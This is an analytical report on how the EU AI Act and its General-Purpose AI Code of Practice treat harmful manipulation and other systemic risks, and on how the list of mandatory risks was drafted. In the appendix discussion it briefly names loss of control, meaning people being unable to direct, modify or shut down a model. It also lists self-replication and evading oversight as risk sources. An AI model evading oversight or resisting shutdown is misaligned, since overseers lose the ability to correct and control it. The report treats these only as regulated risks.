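# Harmful manipulation and societal risks in the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

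## What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages that run to 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* guide. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning products with a particular use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts these into four levels of risk, from practices that the Act bans, through "high-risk" uses such as exam scoring and CV sorting, down to uses that carry little or no risk. A separate chapter covers the large models that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train and that other firms build into their own software. The subject here is that chapter and the code of practice that adds detail to it, in particular how they treat large-scale manipulation of people and wider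 damage to society.

The AI Act addresses manipulation in both its banned practices and its rules on models. The ban on "harmful AI-based manipulation and deception" has applied since February 2025 and covers companies that sell or use a manipulative product. It does not require developers to find out how well a new model can change people's minds, so any such duty has to come from the rules on models.

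### Which models the rules cover

Article 3(63), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider puts it on the market, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market.

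"Significant generality" is vague, and the *General FAQ* to the European Commission's guidelines offers a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters takes roughly that many operations. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A campaign that fine-tunes an existing model to write more persuasive messages would almost never use that much, so the original developer remains responsible for considering such uses beforehand.

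The Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced models (Article 3(64)). The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

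The Act's definition of systemic risk lists harms to fundamental rights and society as a whole alongside harms to safety and public security, without ranking them, and it is not confined to weapons or cyberattacks. But its opening words limit it to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a small, old model can screen job applicants just as unfairly as a new one, a provider could argue that unfair screening is not a systemic risk, however many people it affects. The natural reply is that people use the advanced models in far more places because those models are more capable, so reach and capability are hard to separate. I don't think the text settles this. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

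The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the text that has applied since 27 July 2026, which sets out two ways a model can enter the category. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act expects evaluators to establish with benchmarks and other technical tools. The second is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provision that matters most in practice is the presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for general-purpose models.

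Training compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, but a provider knows the figure before anyone has tested the finished model. The notification deadline depends on this, because the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it.

The provider may use that notification to argue that its model is less capable than meeting the threshold would imply. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a company that delays its safety work while waiting for an answer does so at its own risk. This procedure matters more as time passes, because high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. A model that meets the threshold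 today may be well behind the best ones. The Act therefore obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary. The Commission had not done so in the July 2026 text.

### What Article 55 requires

Providers of models with systemic risk have four duties beyond the ordinary ones on documentation and copyright, according to the unofficial copy of the law on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing, or deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level and their sources. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs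 on against cyberattack.

The duty to assess risk covers a model's development, release and later use. Providers of smaller open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, but according to the European Commission's FAQ, open models with systemic risk get no exemption. A repost of the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes another exception, for models that a company builds into its own systems for purely internal, inessential processes, which also does not apply to models with systemic risk.

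Article 55 does not list the risks that providers must assess. It requires them to look for "possible systemic risks", and Article 3(65) defines systemic risk. Neither article specifies whether providers must test for help with bioweapons, political persuasion, discrimination or all of these, or how much testing is enough.

Article 55 also applies confidentiality rules to the documents that the authorities obtain, including any trade secrets. Outsiders who want to know what a provider assessed must rely largely on what the provider or the AI Office chooses to make public.

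### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) supplies much of the missing detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025, as it announced in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose AI models, while the Safety and Security chapter is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. That chapter lists four specified risks that every signatory must assess (CBRN harm, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and leaves signatories to identify others through an open-ended search.

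Signing the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission states in its questions and answers on the Code that it "does not impose obligations". Article 55 does, however, so a provider that does not sign must still evaluate its models and deal with their risks. It can choose how to show that it has done so. Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code of practice until a harmonised European standard replaces it, and requires all others to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

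Signing the Code makes it easier for a provider to demonstrate compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this. The Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it promises them more predictability and less paperwork. A provider that doesn't sign has to report its own measures and explain why they suffice. In another *General FAQ*, about signing, the European Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the ones in the Code. It adds that such providers may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that reject it, though they are not bound to its list of risks in the way signatories are. A company can also sign some chapters and not others,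 losing the benefits only for those it leaves out, and it can withdraw at any time.

Most of the large Western developers signed the full Code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in early September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Kroet (2025) reported 26 in Euronews when the first names came out on 1 August 2025. The Commission gives no reason on its page for the shorter list. The total matters less than it seems to, because many signatories are small companies and the Safety and Security chapter concerns only developers of the most advanced models.

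xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed that chapter alone and must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. For the purposes of this report it stands where OpenAI and Google stand, because the four specified risks are in the chapter it signed. Meta signed nothing. It announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, according to the law firm UGGC Avocats, in *AI Act*, eight days after the Code came out. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

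### When the duties began

The obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, and providers that put a new model on the EU market from that day had to comply immediately. The Commission could not enforce the obligations or impose fines until 2 August 2026. It also told signatories that it would treat incomplete implementation during that year as good faith, not as a breach. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, describes the Office's approach in that period as very cooperative.

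Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

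Models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers replace their leading models quickly, so this transition probably matters most for older models that are still widely used. Separately, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the deadlines for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not postpone the rules described here. While the proposal was under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose AI models.

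### Company frameworks and the question of this report

Some developers were testing for dangerous capabilities well before the AI Act's requirements applied. They did so under developer frameworks, which are company documents that state which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, such as tightening security or holding back a release. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. No law required these frameworks. The companies said that models might soon become capable of serious harm, and that it was better to decide in advance what evidence would call for stronger safeguards than to decide under the pressure of a launch. Governments also encouraged the practice, and at a summit in Seoul in May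 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. Self-interest very likely played a part too, since a company with a working policy is well placed to argue that the law should resemble it.

The Code requires something similar of its signatories, who must write a Safety and Security Framework that describes, among other things, who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). Companies have been adapting their existing practices to the Code. Two days before the enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety and security work matched the Code.

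A match of that kind could mean that OpenAI changed what it does, or only that it described its existing practice in European terms. The question in this report is which is more common, and so whether a different list of risks has led to different tests. Answering it requires distinguishing between what the Act and the Code require providers to assess, what providers actually assess, and what the AI Office tests itself. A signatory can meet a requirement to assess manipulation with superficial work, and a developer can carefully study a social harm that no rule obliges it to examine. The AI Office's legal power to evaluate a model is not evidence that it has evaluated one, let alone that it has looked at manipulation.

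## Four named risks and an open-ended list

Article 55 doesn't specify which systemic risks a provider has to look for. Appendix 1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter fills much of that gap. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) treats the four specified risks as systemic in every case and leaves each signatory to decide whether its model creates any others. Once a risk counts as systemic, the duties are nearly the same whether the Code specified it or the provider identified it. A provider that concludes a risk is not systemic has little more to do about it.

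### How the Code sorts risks

The five types of risk in Appendix 1.1 are the ones in the Act's definition (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole). They overlap, and almost any serious harm fits at least one of them. Samwald and colleagues add examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their own lists. They include major accidents, public mental health, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. They also include illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising and false content, such as child sexual abuse material. The appendix covers most of what people mean by the social effects of AI, so a provider would struggle to defend a first list that ignored the appendix.

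Appendix 1.2 limits which risks qualify by setting three essential characteristics, also taken from the Act's definition. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

Six further "contributing" characteristics count towards treating a risk as systemic: it grows with the model's capabilities, it grows with the model's reach, it can materialise faster than anyone can respond, it can set off other risks, it is difficult or impossible to reverse, and a small number of actors or events can cause disproportionate damage.

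Samwald and colleagues attach no weights to these six and set no minimum number, so two providers could agree on every fact about a risk and still disagree about whether it is systemic. In doubtful cases, signatories should interpret the appendix in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition. The chapter's recitals also invoke the precautionary principle for risks where there is too little scientific evidence for a complete assessment, and signatories accept there that they should extrapolate current adoption rates when identifying risks. This strengthens the case for including slow harms that grow as more people use a model, but the Act's requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities weakens it.

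Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk. It has fourteen capabilities (things a model can do), ten propensities (things it tends to do), and thirteen affordances and other factors, such as the tools a model can use, its release strategy and its number of users. The capabilities "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" are a single entry. Discriminatory bias and a tendency to produce misinformation appear as propensities. The appendix is open-ended, but its detail is uneven. At least five of the fourteen capabilities bear on loss of control, including self-replication, evading oversight and automating AI research, while only one explicitly mentions fundamental rights.

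Appendix 1.4 names the four specified risks:

- **CBRN:** enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons easier to acquire.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

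According to Samwald and colleagues, the four risks are based on the types, characteristics and sources in the earlier appendices and on international approaches to AI risk. But the chapter doesn't explain how harmful manipulation meets the three essential characteristics, or why discrimination, for example, isn't on the list. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the list as a compromise between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and people who wanted equal concern for others, such as risks to fundamental rights. It also observes that the four risks include almost no reference to fundamental rights outside harmful manipulation. That is a fair description of Appendix 1.4, though the rights missing there appear among the examples in Appendix 1.1.

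### The two routes in Measure 2.1

These appendices take effect through Measure 2.1, which requires a signatory to identify the four specified risks in every case. It can't argue at this stage that its model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, or that smaller models already write propaganda well enough. It may conclude that a risk is low and acceptable, but only after assessing it.

Every other risk has to come through open-ended identification, which has three steps:

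1. The provider compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, using the five types.
2. It analyses their characteristics and sources.
3. It decides, on the basis of that analysis, which of them are systemic risks stemming from the model.

When compiling the list, the provider must consider general research, what it knows about its own model and similar ones, and reports of serious incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of independent experts, and other initiatives the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose.

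The AI Office can therefore influence the list by publishing its concerns or writing to a provider. But the Code only requires the provider to take that information into account, and Measure 2.1 does not allow the AI Office to add a risk directly. Its stronger powers come from the Act. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. According to the European Commission, the taskforce's general purpose is to apply the Code coherently. It would be a natural place to agree on how to treat risks outside the four.

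A provider has a financial reason to keep its list of identified risks short, because each addition commits it to state-of-the-art evaluations, risk modelling and monitoring, and normally to outside evaluators. Samwald and colleagues suggest that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The provider's own staff decide whether a risk is systemic, and the provider bears the cost of that decision. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) raise a similar worry about agents, arguing that extensive provider discretion could dilute the Act's constraints.

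There are some checks on this. The provider must describe its identification process in the Model Report, the document it sends to the AI Office when it releases a model. It must also keep track of its key decisions and give the AI Office the evidence on request. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so a provider that rejects a risk on poor grounds may still be in breach of Article 55. However, the chapter does not expressly require the provider to give a reason for each risk it rejects. The published summary of a Model Report need only contain high-level results, so outsiders may never learn that a provider considered a risk and rejected it.

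There is still a reasonable case for the design. A duty to evaluate everything in Appendix 1.1 would require companies to run state-of-the-art tests on subjects such as non-human welfare, where few tests exist, and would fit poorly with a legal definition that covers only risks specific to advanced capabilities. An open-ended process can also cover new risks without a redraft of the Code. These are good reasons not to name twenty risks, but they don't explain why the provider alone should make the first decision on the rest.

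### What follows once a risk is in

Measure 2.2 requires the provider to develop risk scenarios for each identified risk, describing how the harm might come about. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The analysis in Measures 3.1 to 3.5 starts from those scenarios. The provider first gathers information that is not specific to its model, through literature reviews, forecasts, expert interviews or surveys of how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. It then evaluates the model itself, with methods at least as good as the state of the art. These can include question sets, adversarial testing, simulations, and human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that evaluators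 may find behaviour they were not looking for.

From there the provider models the pathways to harm and estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". After release the provider has to keep monitoring, for instance through user feedback, incident reports and dialogue with affected groups, and must give independent external evaluators free access to the model for this purpose. These measures apply in the same way to specified risks and to risks the provider has identified itself.

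The routes differ again in Measure 4.1, which covers how a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. For a specified risk, the provider must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, and may add other measures such as the model's propensities. At least one tier must be a level that the model has not yet reached. A provider whose model has reached every tier must therefore add another, so it should always have defined the next dangerous level before a model reaches it.

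For any other identified risk, tiers are still the default, but the provider may use "other appropriate systemic risk acceptance criteria" if tiers do not suit the risk. Samwald and colleagues do not define suitability or give examples of other criteria. Some flexibility is sensible, since it is hard to match a capability level to a given amount of discrimination, but a provider could also use that flexibility to give a written judgement instead of a number.

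The choice also affects forecasting. For risks with tiers, Measure 1.1 requires providers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. A provider that uses other criteria for a risk does not have to make this forecast or meet the linked requirement to describe in advance the mitigations each tier would call for.

| Duty | Specified risk | Other risk that the provider identifies as systemic | Other risk that the provider sets aside |
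|---|---|---|---|
| Identification (Measure 2.1) | Automatic | Follows from the provider's own list and analysis | List and analysis only |
| Risk scenarios (2.2) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Background information, evaluations, risk modelling, estimates, monitoring (3.1 to 3.5) | Yes | Yes | No, apart from background information for the list |
| Acceptance criteria (4.1) | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached | The same, or other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk | None |
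| Forecast of when a model will pass the highest tier so far (1.1) | Yes | Only if the provider has set tiers | No |
| Release only if the risk is acceptable (4.2) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent external evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Model Report (7.3) | Results of the assessment | Results of the assessment | Description of the identification process |

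In both middle columns, the provider must also apply a safety margin to account for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and people getting around its safeguards. It must judge the overall systemic risk as well as each individual risk. If the result is not acceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards, and repeat the process from risk identification.

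### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Even for the specified risks, Appendix 2 sets lighter duties for a model that is no more dangerous than one already on the market. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos said that if Anthropic demonstrated the safety of Opus, its largest model, and applied similar mitigations to Sonnet and Haiku, it would have few specific things left to do for the smaller two. The final text follows the same logic but is stricter than his example suggests.

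The provider first needs a safe reference model. A model can qualify if it has completed the Code's full process with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report, or if it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. In either case, the provider must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risks unacceptable.

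The new model must then meet three conditions, separately for each risk. The provider foresees no materially different risk scenario for it. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The two models have no known differences that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

Meeting the conditions for a risk releases the provider from four duties that Samwald and colleagues spell out:

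- It needs no independent external evaluation for that risk before release.
- It need not give external evaluators access to the model for monitoring of that risk afterwards.
- It can skip the six-monthly update of the Model Report, if the model qualifies on every identified risk.
- It need not publish a summary of the Model Report.

Measure 3.2, which covers the provider's own evaluations, contains no such exception. The provider must also justify its use of the exemption in the Model Report, so the AI Office can check the reasoning even where the public sees nothing. METR (2025), which evaluates frontier models, gives the exemption its own section in a template framework drawn mainly from the Code, so it evidently expects companies to use the exemption.

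A light-weight benchmark is a test that takes little effort to run and is usually automatic, such as a set of questions that a program can mark. Such tests work for knowledge of virology or computer security, where answers are right or wrong, but they work badly for manipulation, where the outcome to measure is a change in a person. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own science service, describes safety benchmarks for systemic risks, including the ones in the Code, as still in development.

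The Code has no explicit rule for a risk that lacks a good benchmark. On a strict reading, the exemption is then unavailable, because the benchmarks "must have been run" and there is nothing suitable to run. On a looser reading, a provider could treat general tests of reasoning and knowledge as the relevant benchmarks, find that the new model scores no higher, and conclude that it is no more manipulative. This would be a weak inference, because a company can train a model to be warmer or more persuasive without making it better at mathematics.

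Copies of the chapter differ on this point. The PDF text by Samwald and colleagues mentions only "relevant" benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's web version, *Safety & Security Chapter*, has longer wording that requires the benchmarks to measure both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the systemic risk. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, gives the same longer wording on the unofficial site he runs as one of the vice-chairs, but directs readers to the AI Office's PDF as the authoritative version. A provider could argue for the looser reading under the shorter wording, but the longer wording would nearly rule it out.

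The third condition offers little protection because it covers only known differences, and a provider that has never measured persuasion will know of few. Samwald and colleagues do require a wide safety margin for missing information and measurement error. But if the reference model was on the market before July 2025, it may never have been tested for manipulation.

The exemption will seldom cover a new flagship model, which normally outscores its predecessor on general benchmarks. It is more useful for smaller versions and minor updates, which companies often offer free to the largest number of people. Benchmark scores don't measure how many people use a model. A cheap model with the same score as the reference model but a hundred times as many users could do more harm to public opinion, and the provider would have to identify that under the first condition, as a different risk scenario.

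### Mass election persuasion and emotional dependence

Suppose a political consultancy builds a tool on a commercial model and uses it to hold private conversations with millions of voters before a national election. The tool adapts its arguments to each voter and hides who is paying for it. This is harmful manipulation on almost any reading, and the definition in Appendix 1.4 mentions democratic processes. The developer of the underlying model therefore has to assess this risk, whatever it thinks of the danger.

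The provider must write risk scenarios, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It must also set risk tiers, which it might define by how far a conversation with the model moves voters' opinions compared with a leaflet or a trained canvasser. At least one tier must be above anything the model has achieved. Unless an exception applies, an independent external evaluator must also test the model.

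The provider still has some choice about which scenarios to focus on. Harmful manipulation also covers the deception of high-stakes decision-makers, so a provider might concentrate on scenarios involving a minister or a chief executive and cover elections only briefly. The AI Office could challenge whether that was "appropriate", but the provider could not omit the risk altogether.

Emotional dependence on chatbots does not obviously count as harmful manipulation. Some people might talk to a chatbot for hours each day, come to rely on it for comfort and withdraw from friends and family, without anyone strategically distorting the beliefs of a population. A company that deliberately tuned a model to keep lonely users talking would come closer to harmful manipulation. Providers therefore have to identify this risk through the open-ended process.

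The risk that people become dependent on chatbots should make it onto the provider's list, because public mental health is among the examples in Appendix 1.1. The provider is most likely to drop it when analysing its characteristics. At that stage the provider has to ask whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and it could answer that people also grow attached to older and much weaker chatbots. If so, the risk fails an essential characteristic, and the provider can set it aside without developing scenarios or running evaluations. The counterargument is that better models hold longer and more convincing conversations, remember more and speak aloud, so dependence becomes deeper and more common as capabilities improve. Evaluations might settle this disagreement, but the provider would decide the question before it had any duty to run them.

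In a statement on the Future of Life Institute site, the chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups urge the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They want the rules to cover about 5 to 15 providers rather than everyone whose model passes a fixed compute threshold, and they don't discuss dependence. Still, such a clarification from the Commission would make it easier for a provider to argue that a harm which weaker models also cause is out of scope.

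The other two essential characteristics are easier to meet. A chatbot with very many users in Europe could have a significant effect on public health, and the same model can run inside many companion apps. Signatories accept in the recitals that their assessments should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software into which others will integrate the model. This counts against the objection that dependence comes from an app's design, such as its persona or its reminders to return, and not from the model.

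Dependence fits only some of the six contributing characteristics. It grows with reach and may be hard to reverse for the people concerned, but it develops slowly and does not need a small group of malicious actors to trigger it. Mass election persuasion fits more of the six, since a single well-funded campaign can act quickly and cause damage far out of proportion to its size. It might also have come through open-ended identification, although a provider could have objected that weaker models also write effective campaign messages. The same argument threatens to exclude dependence. Because manipulation is one of the four named risks, it is covered without anyone having to settle that objection first.

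If a provider identified emotional dependence as a systemic risk, it would have to evaluate and monitor it like any other. Measure 4.1 would probably let the provider do without risk tiers, because dependence develops between a person and a product over months and is hard to express as a level of model capability. The provider might instead use the share of heavy users who report distress when the service is unavailable. It would not have to forecast when a future model would be worse.

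If the provider set the risk aside, an incident report could require it to consider the risk again. A signatory that learns its model led to serious harm to someone's mental health, or has good reason to suspect it, must report this to the AI Office within 15 days, or within 10 days if the person died. It must then consider those incidents the next time it compiles its list of risks. This catches the worst individual cases if someone connects them to the model. Dependence that builds up over a year without a crisis would probably never lead to a report.

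## How the list was drafted

The thirteen experts who wrote the Code began with six risks that every signatory would have to assess. They cut the list to five a month later and to four in March 2025. They merged automated AI research into another risk. They also took large-scale discrimination off the mandatory list, and its removal set off much of the public argument about the Code.

### From Recital 110 to the July text

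The drafters started from Recital 110 of the AI Act. Recitals explain what a law is for and help courts interpret it, but they don't create duties. This one gives two groups of examples of systemic risk, without ranking them. The first is general and includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The second consists of risks that "international approaches" had already identified, including misuse and loss of human control, CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias and discrimination, and disinformation.

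The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The second followed on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* appeared in March 2025, and the chairs reported in its introduction that the first draft had received 354 responses and the second 336.

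| Version | Risks every signatory must treat as systemic | Other risks mentioned | What signatories do about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 110 (2024) | None, because the recital only gives examples | All the examples above | Not specified |
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Major accidents, privacy and surveillance, and large-scale harm to health, democracy, rights, the economy or the environment | They "may identify" further risks |
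| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | System reliability, privacy, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, and other large-scale harm | They "commit to considering" them |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | As in December, with non-discrimination, freedom of expression and financial stability now among the examples | The risks are for "potential consideration" |
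| Final text, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Similar to March, with public mental health, economic security and concentration of power added | They "will draw upon" the examples when listing possible risks |

Under the December text, signatories would have had to consider privacy violations and child sexual abuse material, though neither was ever on the mandatory list. The March draft weakened that duty. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also required, for each identified risk, a tier at which a provider would call it unacceptable. The March draft required tiers only for the four selected risks, and Measure 4.1 of the final Code keeps that distinction.

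### Manipulation, discrimination and automated AI research

The November entry on manipulation was broad, covering persuasion, disinformation, election interference, loss of trust in the media and even the "oversimplification of knowledge". In December the chairs dropped persuasion from the title, added the word "harmful", and tied the risk to advanced capabilities. They gave large-scale election interference as their first example.

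The March version covered only the targeted distortion of people's behaviour so that they take decisions they would not otherwise have taken, with significant harm on a large scale. Its examples were now fraud, the manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics. The entry no longer mentioned elections, and democratic processes were listed among the risks for potential consideration. A provider could have argued that shifting voters' opinions was no longer clearly a mandatory subject. The July text restored the references to beliefs and democratic processes and dropped the one to fraud.

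Discrimination, by contrast, became less prominent. The November entry was a single line about large-scale illegal discrimination. In December the chairs limited it to harm arising from a model's own tendencies and excluded deliberate misuse. Their examples were high-stakes automated decisions and the transfer of discriminatory patterns into many products built on one model. By March, non-discrimination was one example among many.

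The December wording helps explain why manipulation stayed on the list and discrimination didn't. The chairs could describe manipulation as something a more capable model does better, so it fitted a legal definition based on advanced capabilities. They described discrimination as a propensity that does damage because people use the model widely. That propensity need not grow with capability, and a more capable model may even have less of it.

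Automated AI research had its own entry in November, because it could speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable new models. In December it became an example within loss of human oversight. The chairs said they had clarified that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves", which would explain the move, though they didn't apply the remark to this entry. In the final text, loss of control may emerge from a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". Signatories still have to consider automated AI research, but they don't need a separate tier for it when they set their tiers for loss of control.

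### The dispute over the March draft

On 25 March 2025 several of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act published *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology. The signatories were Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act; Carme Artigas, who had represented the Spanish Council presidency; Axel Voss; and five other current or former MEPs. They protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", which "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement" between Parliament, Council and Commission. They asked Virkkunen to reject any Code that didn't correct this.

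Their legal argument was that the drafters had confused the question of which models fall under the rules with the question of which risks the providers of those models must assess. The Act decides the first by capability or by impact. On the second, they said, it includes risks to fundamental rights and society as a whole without further narrowing.

The difficulty is that Article 3(65) opens by limiting systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Benifei and his co-signatories left those words out when they quoted the article's list of protected interests. Their stronger point was that the Commission can bring a model under the rules because of its impact. If a model is covered because of its enormous reach, it would be odd to assess only the risks that come from unusual capability.

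The charge that the risks had become voluntary was fair for most rights, although manipulation remained mandatory and the March entry mentioned protected characteristics. The word "suddenly" was less accurate, because discrimination was the only fundamental-rights risk with its own mandatory entry in the earlier drafts.

In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of civil-society organisations and academics supported the negotiators. The group included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's rights group 5Rights, the European Writers' Council and ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression and of the press. It was particularly concerned about child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It warned that providers would choose which of these risks to investigate, and that external evaluators would then examine only those. It also warned that if the Code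 later served as a model for technical standards, fundamental rights would appear in those standards only as background information.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, compared the March list with Recital 110 in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) and noted that the recital explicitly names bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. CDT (2024) had already complained in its comments on the November draft, when discrimination was still on the mandatory list, that the drafters favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over rights harms for which there was evidence.

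Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, made a similar objection from the industry side. In its *EU AI Act* comments on the November draft, it warned that work on the listed risks would draw resources away from risks "more grounded in recent evidence". In its *EU AI Act* comments on the March draft, it still objected to the selected risks, but it welcomed regular updates to the Code because companies could then deal with more immediate concerns instead of predicting the technology years ahead. Hugging Face had its own reasons to dislike model-level duties, which are awkward for open developers because they can't control what others do with a downloaded model. Still, its argument about weak evidence was aimed at the safety risks and did not support removing discrimination from the list.

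Limited evidence from critics suggests that commercial concerns influenced the March draft. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* describes a workshop on the drafting, held under a rule against naming speakers, where one participant spoke of reducing the requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The civil-society signatories feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Such pressure is plausible because a voluntary code achieves little if the main developers refuse to sign. But this evidence doesn't show that any company asked for discrimination to be removed from the list.

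### The chairs' reasons

The chairs' main reason was the legal definition. In their notes to the March draft, they wrote that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They kept this position in July, when their statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* called specificity to the most advanced capabilities "the core component" of the definition.

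The December draft already included this criterion among the considerations that the chairs said they had used to select the risks, and discrimination was one of the risks listed. The law did not change between December and March. Either the chairs had come to apply the criterion more strictly, or they had decided that discrimination never met it. They did not explain which in their notes.

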